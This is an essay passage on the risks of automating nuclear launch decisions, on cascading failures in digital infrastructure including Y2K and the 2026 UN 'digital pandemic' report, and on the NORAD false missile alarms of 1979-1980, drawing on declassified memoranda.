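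Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summed up the proposal as giving artificial intelligence control over the launch button. Lowther and McGiffin's article was more cautious. They admitted that such systems often fail and that a learning system could not practise on real nuclear wars. They wrote that their main concern was the shrinking time for decisions, whichever solution the country chose.

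Lowther and McGiffin's system would be much more exposed to false alarms than Perimeter. Perimeter's officers need signs of nuclear explosions, which are harder to imitate than missile tracks on a screen. The proposed system would have to act on the warning itself, and warning systems have reported imaginary attacks several times, including in 1983.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the new weapons had changed very little. Russia's hypersonic glide vehicle is slower over a long distance than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives leaders more warning, although they can't tell exactly where it will land. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo could threaten ports but not a command centre in Nebraska. Submarines could fire cruise missiles at Washington from near the coast, but they could already do that during the Cold War.

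The cruise missiles are the most serious part of the threat, but if the sensors miss them, as Blair expects, faster decisions would not help because a computer would have nothing to respond to. A trigger like Perimeter's, which responds to explosions, could still work, and so could submarines at sea with orders prepared in advance.

O'Brien also objected that the system might not get reliable data. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that plays the board game Go, but such a program always has complete data on the position of the pieces. Before a war, an enemy would feed false information to American sensors, and once fighting began it might attack the sensors and the communication lines. The designers would then have to decide how the system should treat missing data. If it treated a lost signal as evidence of attack, an ordinary breakdown could help to start a war. O'Brien asked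 how a system that tolerated such losses would do any better than the people it replaced.

He would let artificial intelligence help analysts, because people miss things. In 1962 American intelligence had photographs of a Soviet ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a base known for storing nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not put the evidence together until January 1963, after the missile crisis. But he would leave launch decisions to people, and protect those people with mobile command posts, spare communication links and mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft. Submarines could also carry a "letter of last resort", which tells the captain what to do if the government no longer exists.

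### Testing whether automation makes threats more believable

A threat to start a nuclear war with another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably be suicidal. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Handing a launch decision to a computer might make the threat believable in a similar way, because fear of the consequences will not stop a computer from launching.

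They tested this with an invented crisis. In 2030 Russia invades Estonia, and President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. All the participants first read a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. The participants then read a version in which Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning. In one form of this threat, people controlled the launch. In the other, an artificial intelligence system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO's missiles or aircraft. Western intelligence agencies had confirmed that this system was on.

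The open threat had more effect than the vague warning. Among 800 members of the British public, the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 to 56 per cent, and support for crossing it fell from 54 to 45 per cent. The extra effect of automation was less consistent.

| Sample | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Opposition to crossing Putin's line | Perceived chance of a launch by mistake |
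|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Higher: 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% without automation | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | Higher, by 0.18 on a 7-point scale | No significant difference |

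In the 2023 survey, Schwartz and Horowitz explicitly described the automated threat as one in which a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. They removed this from the later surveys to make the test harder. The politicians' answers are the most relevant to a real crisis, and also the most puzzling. The politicians thought a strike was about equally likely with or without automation, but were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when a computer was in control. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have felt less sure of their own estimates, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The result is suggestive at best, because only 117 politicians took part and they considered only one imaginary crisis.

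Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, use these findings to warn that automation could help an aggressor. They describe Perimeter as fundamentally defensive because it was built to answer a first strike. But a country could also invade a neighbour and program a computer to retaliate against anyone who intervened. They write that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down, although their data on the politicians support only the second claim. They call such systems "incredibly dangerous" and do not recommend them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and doubt that every nuclear power would keep a promise to maintain human control.

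A real government would find it harder to make the threat work. The participants knew for certain that the system was on, whereas an actual enemy might suspect a bluff or a hidden override. The experiments also provide little evidence about retaliation for a nuclear attack. Most people already find that threat believable, so automating it would add less credibility.

### An illustration of when automation would pay

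Suppose that an unprovoked attack and a false trigger would do equal harm, *H*. Let *p* be the yearly chance of an attack without automation, *a* the amount by which automation reduces that chance, and *f* the yearly chance of a false trigger. When these chances are small, the expected harm per year is *p* × *H* without automation and (*p* − *a* + *f*) × *H* with it. Automation therefore reduces expected harm only if *a* is greater than *f*.

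If the chance of an attack is 10 in 10,000 per year and automation would prevent a fifth of attacks, it lowers that chance to 8 in 10,000. Adding a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a false trigger brings the total risk to 9 in 10,000, which is lower than without automation. If the chance of a false trigger is 5 in 10,000, the total rises to 13 in 10,000. The break-even point is 2 in 10,000, or an average of one false trigger in 5,000 years. Even if automation prevented every attack, it would increase the total risk if the chance of a false trigger were above 10 in 10,000. If submarines already deter most attacks, automation can prevent few more.

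If, as Yarynich argued, automatic retaliation also made leaders more patient, and this cut the chance of a mistaken human launch by 3 in 10,000, the break-even point would rise to 5 in 10,000. This benefit depends on the system waiting for explosions, so Lowther and McGiffin's proposal would not provide it. The assumption of equal harm also favors automation, because if an attack came anyway, an automatic system would ensure that the other country's people died too, when without it there might have been no reply.

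Nobody knows the value of a, and surveys about Estonia can't establish it. No nuclear-armed country has ever suffered a nuclear attack, so there is no way to compare attack rates in countries with and without automatic retaliation.

The value of f is just as uncertain. Perimeter has been in service for about 41 years without a launch, but a system with a 7 per cent yearly chance of a false trigger would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of running that long without one. It would take about 15,000 years of operation without a false trigger to show, with the same confidence, that the yearly chance was below 2 in 10,000. Even the 41 years are weak evidence if the system was inactive for most of them, since it would then have had few chances to misfire.

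Engineers could try to calculate f from its parts instead. A false trigger in Perimeter needs a preliminary command, signs of an explosion and silence from the leadership at the same time. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of arising falsely in a crisis, and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in a million. The mistaken command of the 1970s shows that a false preliminary command is possible. False silence is possible too, since Russia's central command system periodically went into a neutral state in the late 1990s and could not send orders, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*. But a single accidental nuclear explosion near the capital could cause both the signs of an explosion and the silence. If those two always occurred together, the chance of a false trigger would be 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher. Peacetime tests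 can't show how often they would.

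## Two views of large network failures

Some researchers think a large network failure could become a global catastrophe despite every attempt to repair it, because many people depend on the same few systems and the failure of one could bring down the rest. Others expect even a very large outage to be expensive but temporary. Both sides can cite the Y2K bug, a date fault that threatened computers worldwide at the start of 2000.

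### How safe inventions could make a fragile world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He calls this the vulnerable world hypothesis. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), Manheim argues that a civilisation could collapse without drawing a black ball. People build new technologies on top of old ones, so even harmless inventions can add up to a system with more and more ways to fail. He hypothesises that if technological development continues indefinitely, this fragility will grow until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

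He begins with a simple model in which a system needs every one of its *N* parts, and part *i* fails independently with probability *F*ᵢ. The system fails with probability 1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂)…(1 − *F*ₙ). If each part has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, a system with three parts has about a 3 per cent chance, and a system with fifty parts has about a 40 per cent chance.

A family farm, for example, once needed the family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, and could borrow from the neighbours if it lost one of these. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised chips and distant servers that calculate how much water the crops need. If the servers fail, a dairy farmer may not know how much feed is in stock or how much to order. The formula exaggerates the danger when the missing part has a substitute. Manheim admits that real systems are more complicated, but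 says more realistic models show the same trend.

He adds three conditions that must hold for fragility to cause a collapse. People must be unable to return to simpler technology, perhaps because they have scrapped the old machines and the workers who understood them have left. Failures must be rare enough that systems become too complex to maintain or replace before one happens. Finally, failures must either spread from one system to the next or come from a source that many systems share.

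Manheim's best evidence is for shared sources. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory, which the tsunami had shut down. Spectre, a security flaw in computer processors, affected every chip that used a common technique for working faster, whichever company made it. But these problems caused disruption rather than collapse, and he thinks the risk in farming is probably "not yet critical".

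Companies have some reason to prevent such failures, but perhaps not enough. A company can lose only what it owns, so it has little reason to pay for protection against the further losses its failure would impose on others. Manheim also thinks that moderate spending on reliability could backfire by preventing many of the small breakdowns that reveal weaknesses. The system would then be larger and more interconnected by the time a serious breakdown occurred.

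Manheim's claim is the most severe, since he thinks complete collapse might lead to extinction. But his prediction is conditional and about the long run, and he gives no date or yearly probability. He also lists ways it could be wrong: future inventions might make critical systems sturdier as well as more efficient, societies might become rich enough to afford plenty of spares, or engineers might get much better at finding hidden weaknesses.

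He concedes that today's computer networks are not fragile, because engineers designed them to keep working when parts fail. But he argues that the engineers planned for the faults they expected and kept backups to a minimum to save money. A network could survive thousands of broken disks and still fail because of something nobody had considered.

### Small shocks and weak societies

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, object to how researchers usually study existential risk. Most start with a spectacular event, such as an asteroid impact, and ask whether it could kill everyone. Liu and his colleagues borrow a formula from the study of natural disasters instead:

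existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

In an earthquake zone, the hazard is the earthquake, the vulnerability is the weakness of the buildings, and the exposure comes from having built them there. The formula implies that halving the vulnerability reduces the risk as much as halving the hazard, and that a small hazard could destroy a society that was already very weak.

They classify the internet and other worldwide infrastructure as exposure, because a local problem can spread through it to everyone. They classify flaws in the chips that most computers use as a vulnerability, along with launch on warning. They describe launch on warning as deliberate, because governments accept some risk of accidental war in return for a stronger deterrent.

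The formula helps organise the problem, but nobody can calculate with it, because there is no agreed scale for how vulnerable a civilisation is. For evidence, Liu and his colleagues rely mainly on historians who think past civilisations sometimes fell after minor shocks. Those civilisations covered only part of the world and had no computers. The comparison is a reason to look for slow routes to extinction, but it does not show that a network failure would be one.

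Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, use a lower threshold. Their rough benchmark for a global catastrophe is the death of at least 10 per cent of humanity, or more than 800 million people today. They are particularly interested in *amplification*, in which a shock causes far more harm than its direct effects. In 2021, for example, a single container ship blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade.

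They borrow a thought experiment to explain how connections can be both good and bad. A hundred ladders lean against a wall. If someone ties them together, each ladder is less likely to fall, but if one does fall, they all will. Similarly, trade and communications can help a region through a local shortage but also make a very large shock more likely to spread.

They also describe *latent risk*, a danger that has no effect until conditions change. For instance, if farmers forget how to work without modern machinery, the loss of that skill does no harm until the machinery is unavailable. A collapse could then be hard to reverse, and might eventually lead to extinction even if the original disaster had left the Earth habitable. But Arnscheidt and his colleagues write that complete extinction "remains a high bar" and that nobody knows whether a global collapse would be permanent. Their article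 is a review with no new data. The loss of trade at Suez was very far from their benchmark.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) applies similar reasoning to artificial intelligence, also as a hypothesis. Many smaller disruptions could gradually weaken markets, democratic institutions and public trust until a modest shock sets off a cascade.

### A "digital pandemic"

In May 2026 two United Nations bodies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, published *When digital systems fail* with the French university Sciences Po. Sciences Po researchers wrote the report with an international panel of experts. It warns of a "digital pandemic", a large, worsening failure of critical digital systems. It calls this plausible and gives three scenarios.

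| Trigger | What fails | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A solar storm like the one in 1859 | Satellite navigation and timing, then power grids, then data centres as their backup power runs out | Months, because replacing a large transformer takes 12 to 18 months |
| A six-day heatwave | Cooling in data centres, then hospital data, card payments and emergency alerts | From 4 to 31 hours, depending on the service |
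| An undersea disaster that cuts several cables | Internet access across a region, then bank clearing, port software and patient records | About three weeks |

The scenarios help identify dependencies that people might overlook. Banks, for example, use satellite time signals to put transactions in order, so a solar storm could stop payments even if the banks' own computers were working. In the heatwave scenario, a health authority discovers that its system for finding hospital beds depends on an overheated data centre. Nobody had consulted the authority when the system moved there.

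The experts also argue that people have lost the ability to manage without computers. Hospital staff who have only used electronic records may be unable to find a patient's history, and a bank branch without cash can't serve its customers. Pilots have already had to take special courses to keep practicing flying without satellite navigation. That example supports the warning but also shows that training can preserve old skills.

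According to ITU, estimates of the chance of a storm like the one in 1859 range from under 2 per cent to about 12 per cent per decade. The report gives no probability for the other two scenarios and describes all three as illustrations rather than "probabilistic predictions". But ITU wrote on the report's launch page that a digital pandemic "may be more likely than it seems". The report has not gone through formal peer review.

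One of the report's main statistics is also less relevant than it looks. ITU states, as if from observed outages, that knock-on effects cause up to 89 per cent of the digital disruptions that follow natural hazards. The figure comes from a simulation. *Infrastructure failure cascades quintuple risk of storm and flood-induced service disruptions* (Mühlhofer, Bresch and Koks, 2024) modelled the effects of 700 past floods and tropical cyclones in 30 countries. It found that cascades accounted for 64 to 89 per cent of disruptions to basic services, which included healthcare, transport and power as well as communications. In nearly three-quarters of the events, the disruption spread beyond the area that the storm or flood had hit. This is good evidence that failures spread, but it is modelled and not specifically about digital services.

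The solar storm could cause a disaster across whole continents, while the other two scenarios are regional. None of the three includes a death toll from the digital failure, and the report does not claim that such a failure could cause human extinction. The storm's effects last longest because it destroys transformers, and factories have to build replacements. A computer fault that left the equipment intact would usually be much quicker to repair, so the storm scenario supports concern about power grids more than concern about software.

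### The case that outages are costly but bounded

The opposite view appears in *Breakdown of existential risks*, a discussion on the internet forum LessWrong about a table that listed "global computer failures" among existential risks. The table was credited to the researcher Anders Sandberg. Someone objected that such a failure "would suck, but it wouldn't be the end of the world". The reply was that people depend on global trade for food and medicine, and that trade now depends on computers.

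Another commenter accepted, with some effort, that a computer catastrophe might kill 90 to 99 per cent of humanity, but could not see how it would leave too few people anywhere to sustain the species. The commenter asked whether any papers had made that case. A respondent named none and argued instead that the number of deaths was the wrong measure. Earlier societies industrialised using easily reached coal and oil, most of which is now gone. If civilisation fell back to pre-industrial conditions, it might stay there even if many people survived.

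A permanent collapse of this kind would count as an existential catastrophe, so the reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only extinction matters. But it assumes that civilisation has already collapsed, and gives no reason to expect a computer failure to cause that. Manheim, Liu and Arnscheidt help to explain how a collapse might happen, but none of them traces a particular computer failure through each step to extinction.

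There are also good reasons to expect such a failure to stop short of collapse. Unlike a war, most software faults leave farms, roads, water pipes and skilled workers unharmed, so engineers can concentrate on getting the equipment running again. They may be able to restore an older version of a program, disconnect a faulty machine or operate equipment by hand. Everyone who depends on the system has a reason to help, and regions where the networks still work can send equipment and advice.

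Even in the UN scenarios, people improvise a good deal. During the heatwave, hospitals coordinate by telephone and officials broadcast warnings by radio. In the region without internet, people use high-frequency radio and carry documents by hand. Tonga lost its only international cable in a volcanic eruption in 2022 and was cut off for five weeks, but a repair ship could still come from Papua New Guinea. Such cases show that people can manage for some weeks while the rest of the world keeps working. They provide much less evidence about a failure everywhere at once, when every country would want the same engineers and spare parts.

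### The year 2000 problem

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, was a fault that computers across the world shared. In the 1950s and 1960s computer memory was very expensive, so programmers saved space by storing only the last two digits of the year. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem explained in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999) that these programmers expected companies and governments to replace the programs long before this mattered. Many of the programs were still running decades later.

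A program that stored 1999 as 99 would store 2000 as 00, and might treat it as 1900. If it calculated the age of someone born in 1965, it would subtract 65 from 00 and get −65. A payment due in January 2000 could appear to be almost a century late. This was a common-mode failure on an enormous scale, but unlike most such failures, its date was known in advance.

FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* quotes Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, as saying in June 1998 that he didn't know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession. In the same remarks, he warned that American organisations might have serious problems even if every one of them fixed its own computers. By early 1999 the committee was more optimistic about the United States and expected no major or long-term breakdown of essential services there, according to Internet Scout's summary of its report.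 It was more worried about other countries, and especially about Russia's nuclear power and missile systems.

Because of the worry about missiles, American and Russian officers watched data from the American early-warning system together over the new year, at an air base in Colorado. If a date fault blanked a screen or displayed an attack that was not happening, they could consult one another before either government reacted. Even someone who expected the fault to do little damage could support this precaution, because a single mistake about missiles might have been disastrous.

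Governments and companies also spent a great deal on repairs. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, gives an estimate of about $100 billion for the United States, including about $8.5 billion by the federal government. Other estimates for the country ran as high as $225 billion, and estimates for the world ranged from $320 billion to $500 billion. Some of this money paid for new equipment that organisations would eventually have bought anyway, so the extra cost of the problem was lower than these totals suggest.

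When the date arrived, hundreds of things went wrong, but none caused serious disruption. The government paid some Medicare bills late, credit card companies charged some customers twice, and emergency telephone lines had trouble in several places. An American spy satellite system lost some of its capability, and the Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage.

Other failures certainly went unreported. Thirty-two countries listed no incidents on an official international website, although reliable news organisations had found many in those countries. Bennett said that people abroad had been too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. But a long blackout or the collapse of a banking system would have been very hard to hide, so the missing reports probably concern smaller failures.

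### A needless scare or a successful repair

The quiet new year is weak evidence about how dangerous the fault had been. Suppose a quiet new year was 99 per cent likely if the scare was needless, and 90 per cent likely if the danger was real but repairs were thorough. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should then raise their confidence that the scare was needless only from 50 to 52 per cent. A country that had repaired nothing would be a far better test. If a real danger gave it only a 20 per cent chance of a quiet new year, a quiet result would raise the same person's confidence from 50 to 83 per cent.

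No country provided such a clean test, but most analysts agreed that Italy, Spain and Russia had spent less per person than the United States, and they too avoided major disruption. The committee admitted that the results abroad were "somewhat surprising" and offered several explanations.

One reason was that outsiders had known little about how much other countries relied on computers. The United States had about a quarter of the world's computer assets, and its systems were more interconnected than most, so it had more to repair. Another reason was that many countries did a lot of work in the last two months of 1999, using tools and experience from countries that had started earlier. Some set their computers' clocks back, which postponed the year 2000 problem. Multinational companies also fixed their foreign offices and pressed local suppliers to prepare. Countries that were too late to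 repair everything put extra staff on duty or switched to manual operation.

These explanations are plausible, and they make the comparison less damaging to the view that the repairs were necessary. But they also weaken the case for expecting a catastrophe, because if a country could avoid serious trouble with a few months of hurried repairs, a changed clock and some extra staff, the fault was easier to contain than many people had feared.

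The best evidence that the year 2000 threat was exaggerated concerns embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as pumps and medical devices. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts predicted that 2 to 3 per cent of them would fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 put the figure at 0.001 per cent, at least 2,000 times lower. Repairs are unlikely to explain most of that difference, since the tests took place before the date changed to 2000 and led experts to revise their prediction. This evidence does not extend to ordinary software, where programmers found and corrected real date faults.

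The Senate committee concluded that the effort had been justified. It had spent almost two years urging people to prepare, so it had some interest in reaching that conclusion. Its argument is still reasonable, even if the danger turned out to be smaller than predicted, because it is based on what people knew in 1998. Predicted failure rates were much higher then, and waiting for better evidence might have left too little time for repairs.

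Y2K is an imperfect test of Manheim's hypothesis. It shows that a fault can spread through the world's computers for decades because programmers copy a convenient habit. But his hypothesis is about weaknesses that are hard to find, and engineers knew the Y2K deadline years in advance. They would have no time to test repairs for an unexpected fault, or share them with other countries, before it caused failures.

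The success of manual operation in 2000 is also less reassuring now. Many of the people on duty that night had done their jobs before they were computerised, and the old equipment was often still there. ITU warns that organisations have since lost many of their manual skills and no longer test their manual procedures.

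## How close the false alarms came to a launch

American and Russian officers watched missile data together on the last night of 1999 in case the date change caused a false alarm. False alarms had already happened for other reasons. NORAD's computers had reported Soviet attacks that were not happening in 1979 and 1980, and a Soviet satellite had reported an American attack in 1983. Historians can follow the American alarms almost minute by minute because the National Security Archive has obtained many of the secret memoranda officials wrote in the following days. Some of these officials were responsible for the system and had an interest in defending it, but they told the president things they did not tell the press.

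### 9 November 1979

The screens at NORAD's command post, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, suddenly showed a mass of Soviet missiles, 1,400 of them according to a later National Security Archive collection. The same attack appeared at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska and at the Pentagon. Wright notes that it looked like an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, unlike the false warnings the operators had seen before.

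Harold Brown, the secretary of defence, explained the alarm to President Carter in a top-secret memorandum, preserved in the White House file *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). According to Brown, a simulated attack used for testing had got into the live warning display. NORAD staff could not tell immediately that it was false, so they began the procedure for an incoming mass missile raid. The officer in charge at the Pentagon called a Threat Assessment Conference.

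Within a minute, officers in Nebraska and at the Pentagon noticed that the sensor data they received directly did not match the data from NORAD's computers. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles from submarines, but the radars that should have been tracking them showed none.

Brown wrote that the conference correctly judged the attack to be false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, and adds that the test data ran for three. The eight minutes ended when NORAD formally assessed that no attack was under way, so the two figures may measure the time to different events.

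Accounts also differ about which forces responded. NORAD launched ten fighter aircraft. The president's airborne command post, a converted Boeing 747 from which he could direct a nuclear war, took off without him. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), adds that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, also writes that the bomber and missile forces went on full alert.

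Brown told Carter that nobody had activated a nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any American nuclear force, which contradicts the popular version. His account is more reliable because he was writing in secret to a president who could check it, and he admitted that the launches of the fighters and the command post needed correcting. The popular version's detail about bomber crews may come from June 1980, when crews did start their engines.

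### The "training tape"

Pentagon officials told reporters that someone at NORAD had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion. NORAD was testing a new computer system, 427M, with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow appeared on the live display.

NORAD's investigators spent four months on the problem but never found out exactly what had gone wrong. Their last test, in February 1980, still failed to reproduce the fault. Hartinger (1980), the general in command of NORAD, told the Air Force's chief of staff that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both. Controlling who handled the tapes could have prevented a repeat if one person had picked up the wrong tape, but NORAD could not be sure that this was the cause.

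The mistake was possible because NORAD was testing software on a system connected to the live warning network. Its officers had asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request was turned down for lack of money. After the alarm, the Pentagon banned anyone from connecting the test computer without warning everyone concerned, and Brown assured Carter that this had made a recurrence impossible.

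He was proved wrong within four months. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two more cases in which test data entered the system as real. On 5 March, a west-coast radar that was not yet in service reported a simulated missile to NORAD as real. The next day, during a test of the satellite system, someone set a switch at a ground station in Australia to the wrong position. Two memoranda written on 7 March differ on whether the operator there or the staff in Colorado made the mistake.

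No forces moved on either day. Generals were supervising both tests, and for the second the testers had given every command post 72 hours' notice and kept a telephone line open. The new rules had failed to keep test data out of the live system, but they had made it much easier to recognise. In September 1980 NORAD made a more lasting repair by opening a test centre outside the mountain with no electrical connection to the live system.

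The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter on 14 November that the alarm had been "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially concerned by press reports that nobody had told the president or the defence secretary. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, took it more seriously, writing that such false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. The American reply called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable".

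### The faulty chip of 1980

The alarms of 1980 began elsewhere in the system, in a multiplexer, a smaller machine that turned the results from NORAD's main computer into messages for the other command posts. The main computer correctly showed no attack, but a chip in the multiplexer failed and began to put 2s among the zeros that stood for the number of missiles in NORAD's routine test messages.

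The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's memorandum to Carter of 7 June, gives the numbers that appeared. The alternate command post was the Pentagon's reserve centre in Maryland.

| Date | Strategic Air Command | Pentagon | Alternate command post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 missiles, for six seconds | Nothing | 9,000 missiles, briefly |
| 3 June | 2 submarine missiles, then 200; later 2,020 land-based missiles | 200 submarine missiles, then 220 land-based missiles | Nothing |
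| 6 June | 2,000 land-based missiles | 6 missiles | 2,020 missiles |

Zeros wrongly replaced by 2s explain most of these numbers. In a field of three zeros, a 2 in the last place gives 002, or two missiles, a 2 in the first place gives 200, and two errors can give 220. In a field of four zeros, the same fault can give 2,000 or 2,020.

A single wrong bit could have turned a 0 into a 2, because the usual binary code for digits writes 0 as 0000 and 2 as 0010. The suspect chip was a common type, the 74175, which stores four bits. However, 9 is 1001 and 6 is 0110, so the reports of 9,000 missiles on 28 May and 6 missiles on 6 June would each have needed two wrong bits. Brown mentions only 2s and does not account for either number.

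Computers often catch such errors by attaching a check number to each message. In a simple version, the sender adds up the digits, so the message 000 carries the check number 0. If a fault changes the message to 200 in transit, the receiver gets a sum of 2 instead of 0 and rejects the message. This works only if the sender calculates the check number before the fault occurs. The faulty chip at NORAD was in the machine that composed the message, so a check number calculated from the finished message would have matched the false count.

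Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they reported that NORAD introduced a check on the whole path from its computer to the command posts only after the alarms. Until then, NORAD had no way of knowing what its system was sending out. Its screens never showed an attack because they received their data by another route.

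The command posts saw different numbers because the chip corrupted messages at random, sometimes to one post and sometimes to another, with the 2s in different places. These differences helped the officers recognize the false alarm, because a real attack would have looked much the same at every post.

### Thirty-three minutes on 3 June

The main alarm began at about 2.26 a.m. Washington time, when the Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Even so, within two minutes the duty controller had ordered the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

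The screen soon cleared, and the head of the Strategic Air Command ordered the crews to switch off their engines but stay on board. Meanwhile, the president's 747 had taxied into position for take-off. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to the defence secretary, the senior watch officer told the plane's crew to hold there.

Six minutes after the first warning, the screen in Nebraska showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Six minutes after that, 200 submarine missiles appeared at the Pentagon, and the duty officer called a Missile Display Conference. The Pentagon's screen then showed 220 land-based missiles, all apparently already landed. The duty officer raised the call to a Threat Assessment Conference, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. By then NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, but the plane stayed in the air for several hours. The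 conference ended 32 minutes after the first warning, and the bomber alert ended a minute later.

In another memorandum, *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), Brown told the president that the right people had recognised the error within two or three minutes. According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers doubted the alarm because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different things.

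Command posts outside NORAD could check only some of the sensors directly. Satellites and the newest coastal radars sent their data to all four command posts, but the radars that tracked land-based missiles reported only to NORAD. When 2,020 land-based missiles appeared on screens in Nebraska, officers there could see that the satellites had detected no launches, but they had to rely on NORAD for the radar readings. This worked because NORAD's own computers and telephones were working. A fault that also affected NORAD's screens, as in 1979, would have left the officers in Nebraska with less information for judging the alarm.

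Crews started the engines to protect the bombers. In the 1950s and 1960s, the Strategic Air Command kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times. By 1980 the bombers waited on the ground, where missiles could destroy them, so crews prepared to take off at the first warning, however unlikely. Brown stressed that this was not even the beginning of a retaliatory attack. The Press (1980), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that bombers needed a direct order from the president to fly past a fixed line in the far north. The Soviet news agency Tass nevertheless claimed that the world had been on the brink of nuclear war for several minutes.

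### The search for the fault

After the June alarm, Carter asked whether the two computer systems were connected and what had put the missiles on the screens. Brzezinski (1980), in *Missile Warning Incident*, replied that the systems were connected, but that the connection did not seem to have caused the trouble, and that nobody yet knew what had.

NORAD's engineers installed a program to catch the error if it happened again. They also set up the computers exactly as they had been on 3 June, hoping to reproduce the error. On the afternoon of 6 June the displays showed false missiles again, and the new program did not catch the error. Bomber crews started their engines a second time, even though everyone now knew that the system was sending false warnings. NORAD said almost at once that it had no confidence in the displays, but the Strategic Air Command took 17 minutes to end its alert.

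This time the officers went no further than a Missile Display Conference. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, appears to be wrong in listing 6 June among the Threat Assessment Conferences. In the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, Odom told Brzezinski that the alarm had stayed below that level and that the president's plane had not moved.

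Brown told Carter that the failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that the situation was "very serious". He remained sure that the United States would not attack because of false information, but he also worried that officers who had seen many false alarms might ignore a real one. He wanted officials to be "brutally honest internally" while they made the repairs with as little publicity as possible.

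The evidence that the chip caused the alarms is strong but not conclusive. NORAD's talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), notes that the same computer configuration was in use during all three alarms, and laboratories ruled out tarnish on the chip's pins as the cause. Hart and Goldwater's report lists the chip as the confirmed cause. But in July Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect circuit fail again in tests. Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Intermittent faults are often hard to reproduce, so this does not rule out the chip, but the test results and the unexplained figures of 6 and 9,000 leave some doubt.

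### What changed after June 1980

NORAD switched computers, changed the format of the test message, and added a screen that showed its officers what they were sending to everyone else. An alarm sounded at NORAD if a message reporting an attack went out. The command posts also kept a telephone line permanently open so they could compare what they saw without setting up a conference.

The Strategic Air Command also changed its rules. Before June, the duty officer could alert the bombers on any indication of an attack. Afterwards, he normally had to compare NORAD's message with data directly from the sensors. According to Budura's paper, the crews would now wait until NORAD had at least medium confidence in the warning or the sensor data itself indicated an attack. Under this rule, the crews would not have started their engines on either day in June.

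These repairs dealt well with a fault between NORAD and the other command posts, but would not have stopped every kind of false alarm. On 15 March 1980, for example, a Soviet submarine exercise had led to a Threat Assessment Conference because the possible path of one real missile seemed to reach the United States. GAO thought the failures of 1979 and June 1980 had been preventable, but it expected sensors to keep producing some false warnings because no system could allow for every exception.

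### The night call to Brzezinski

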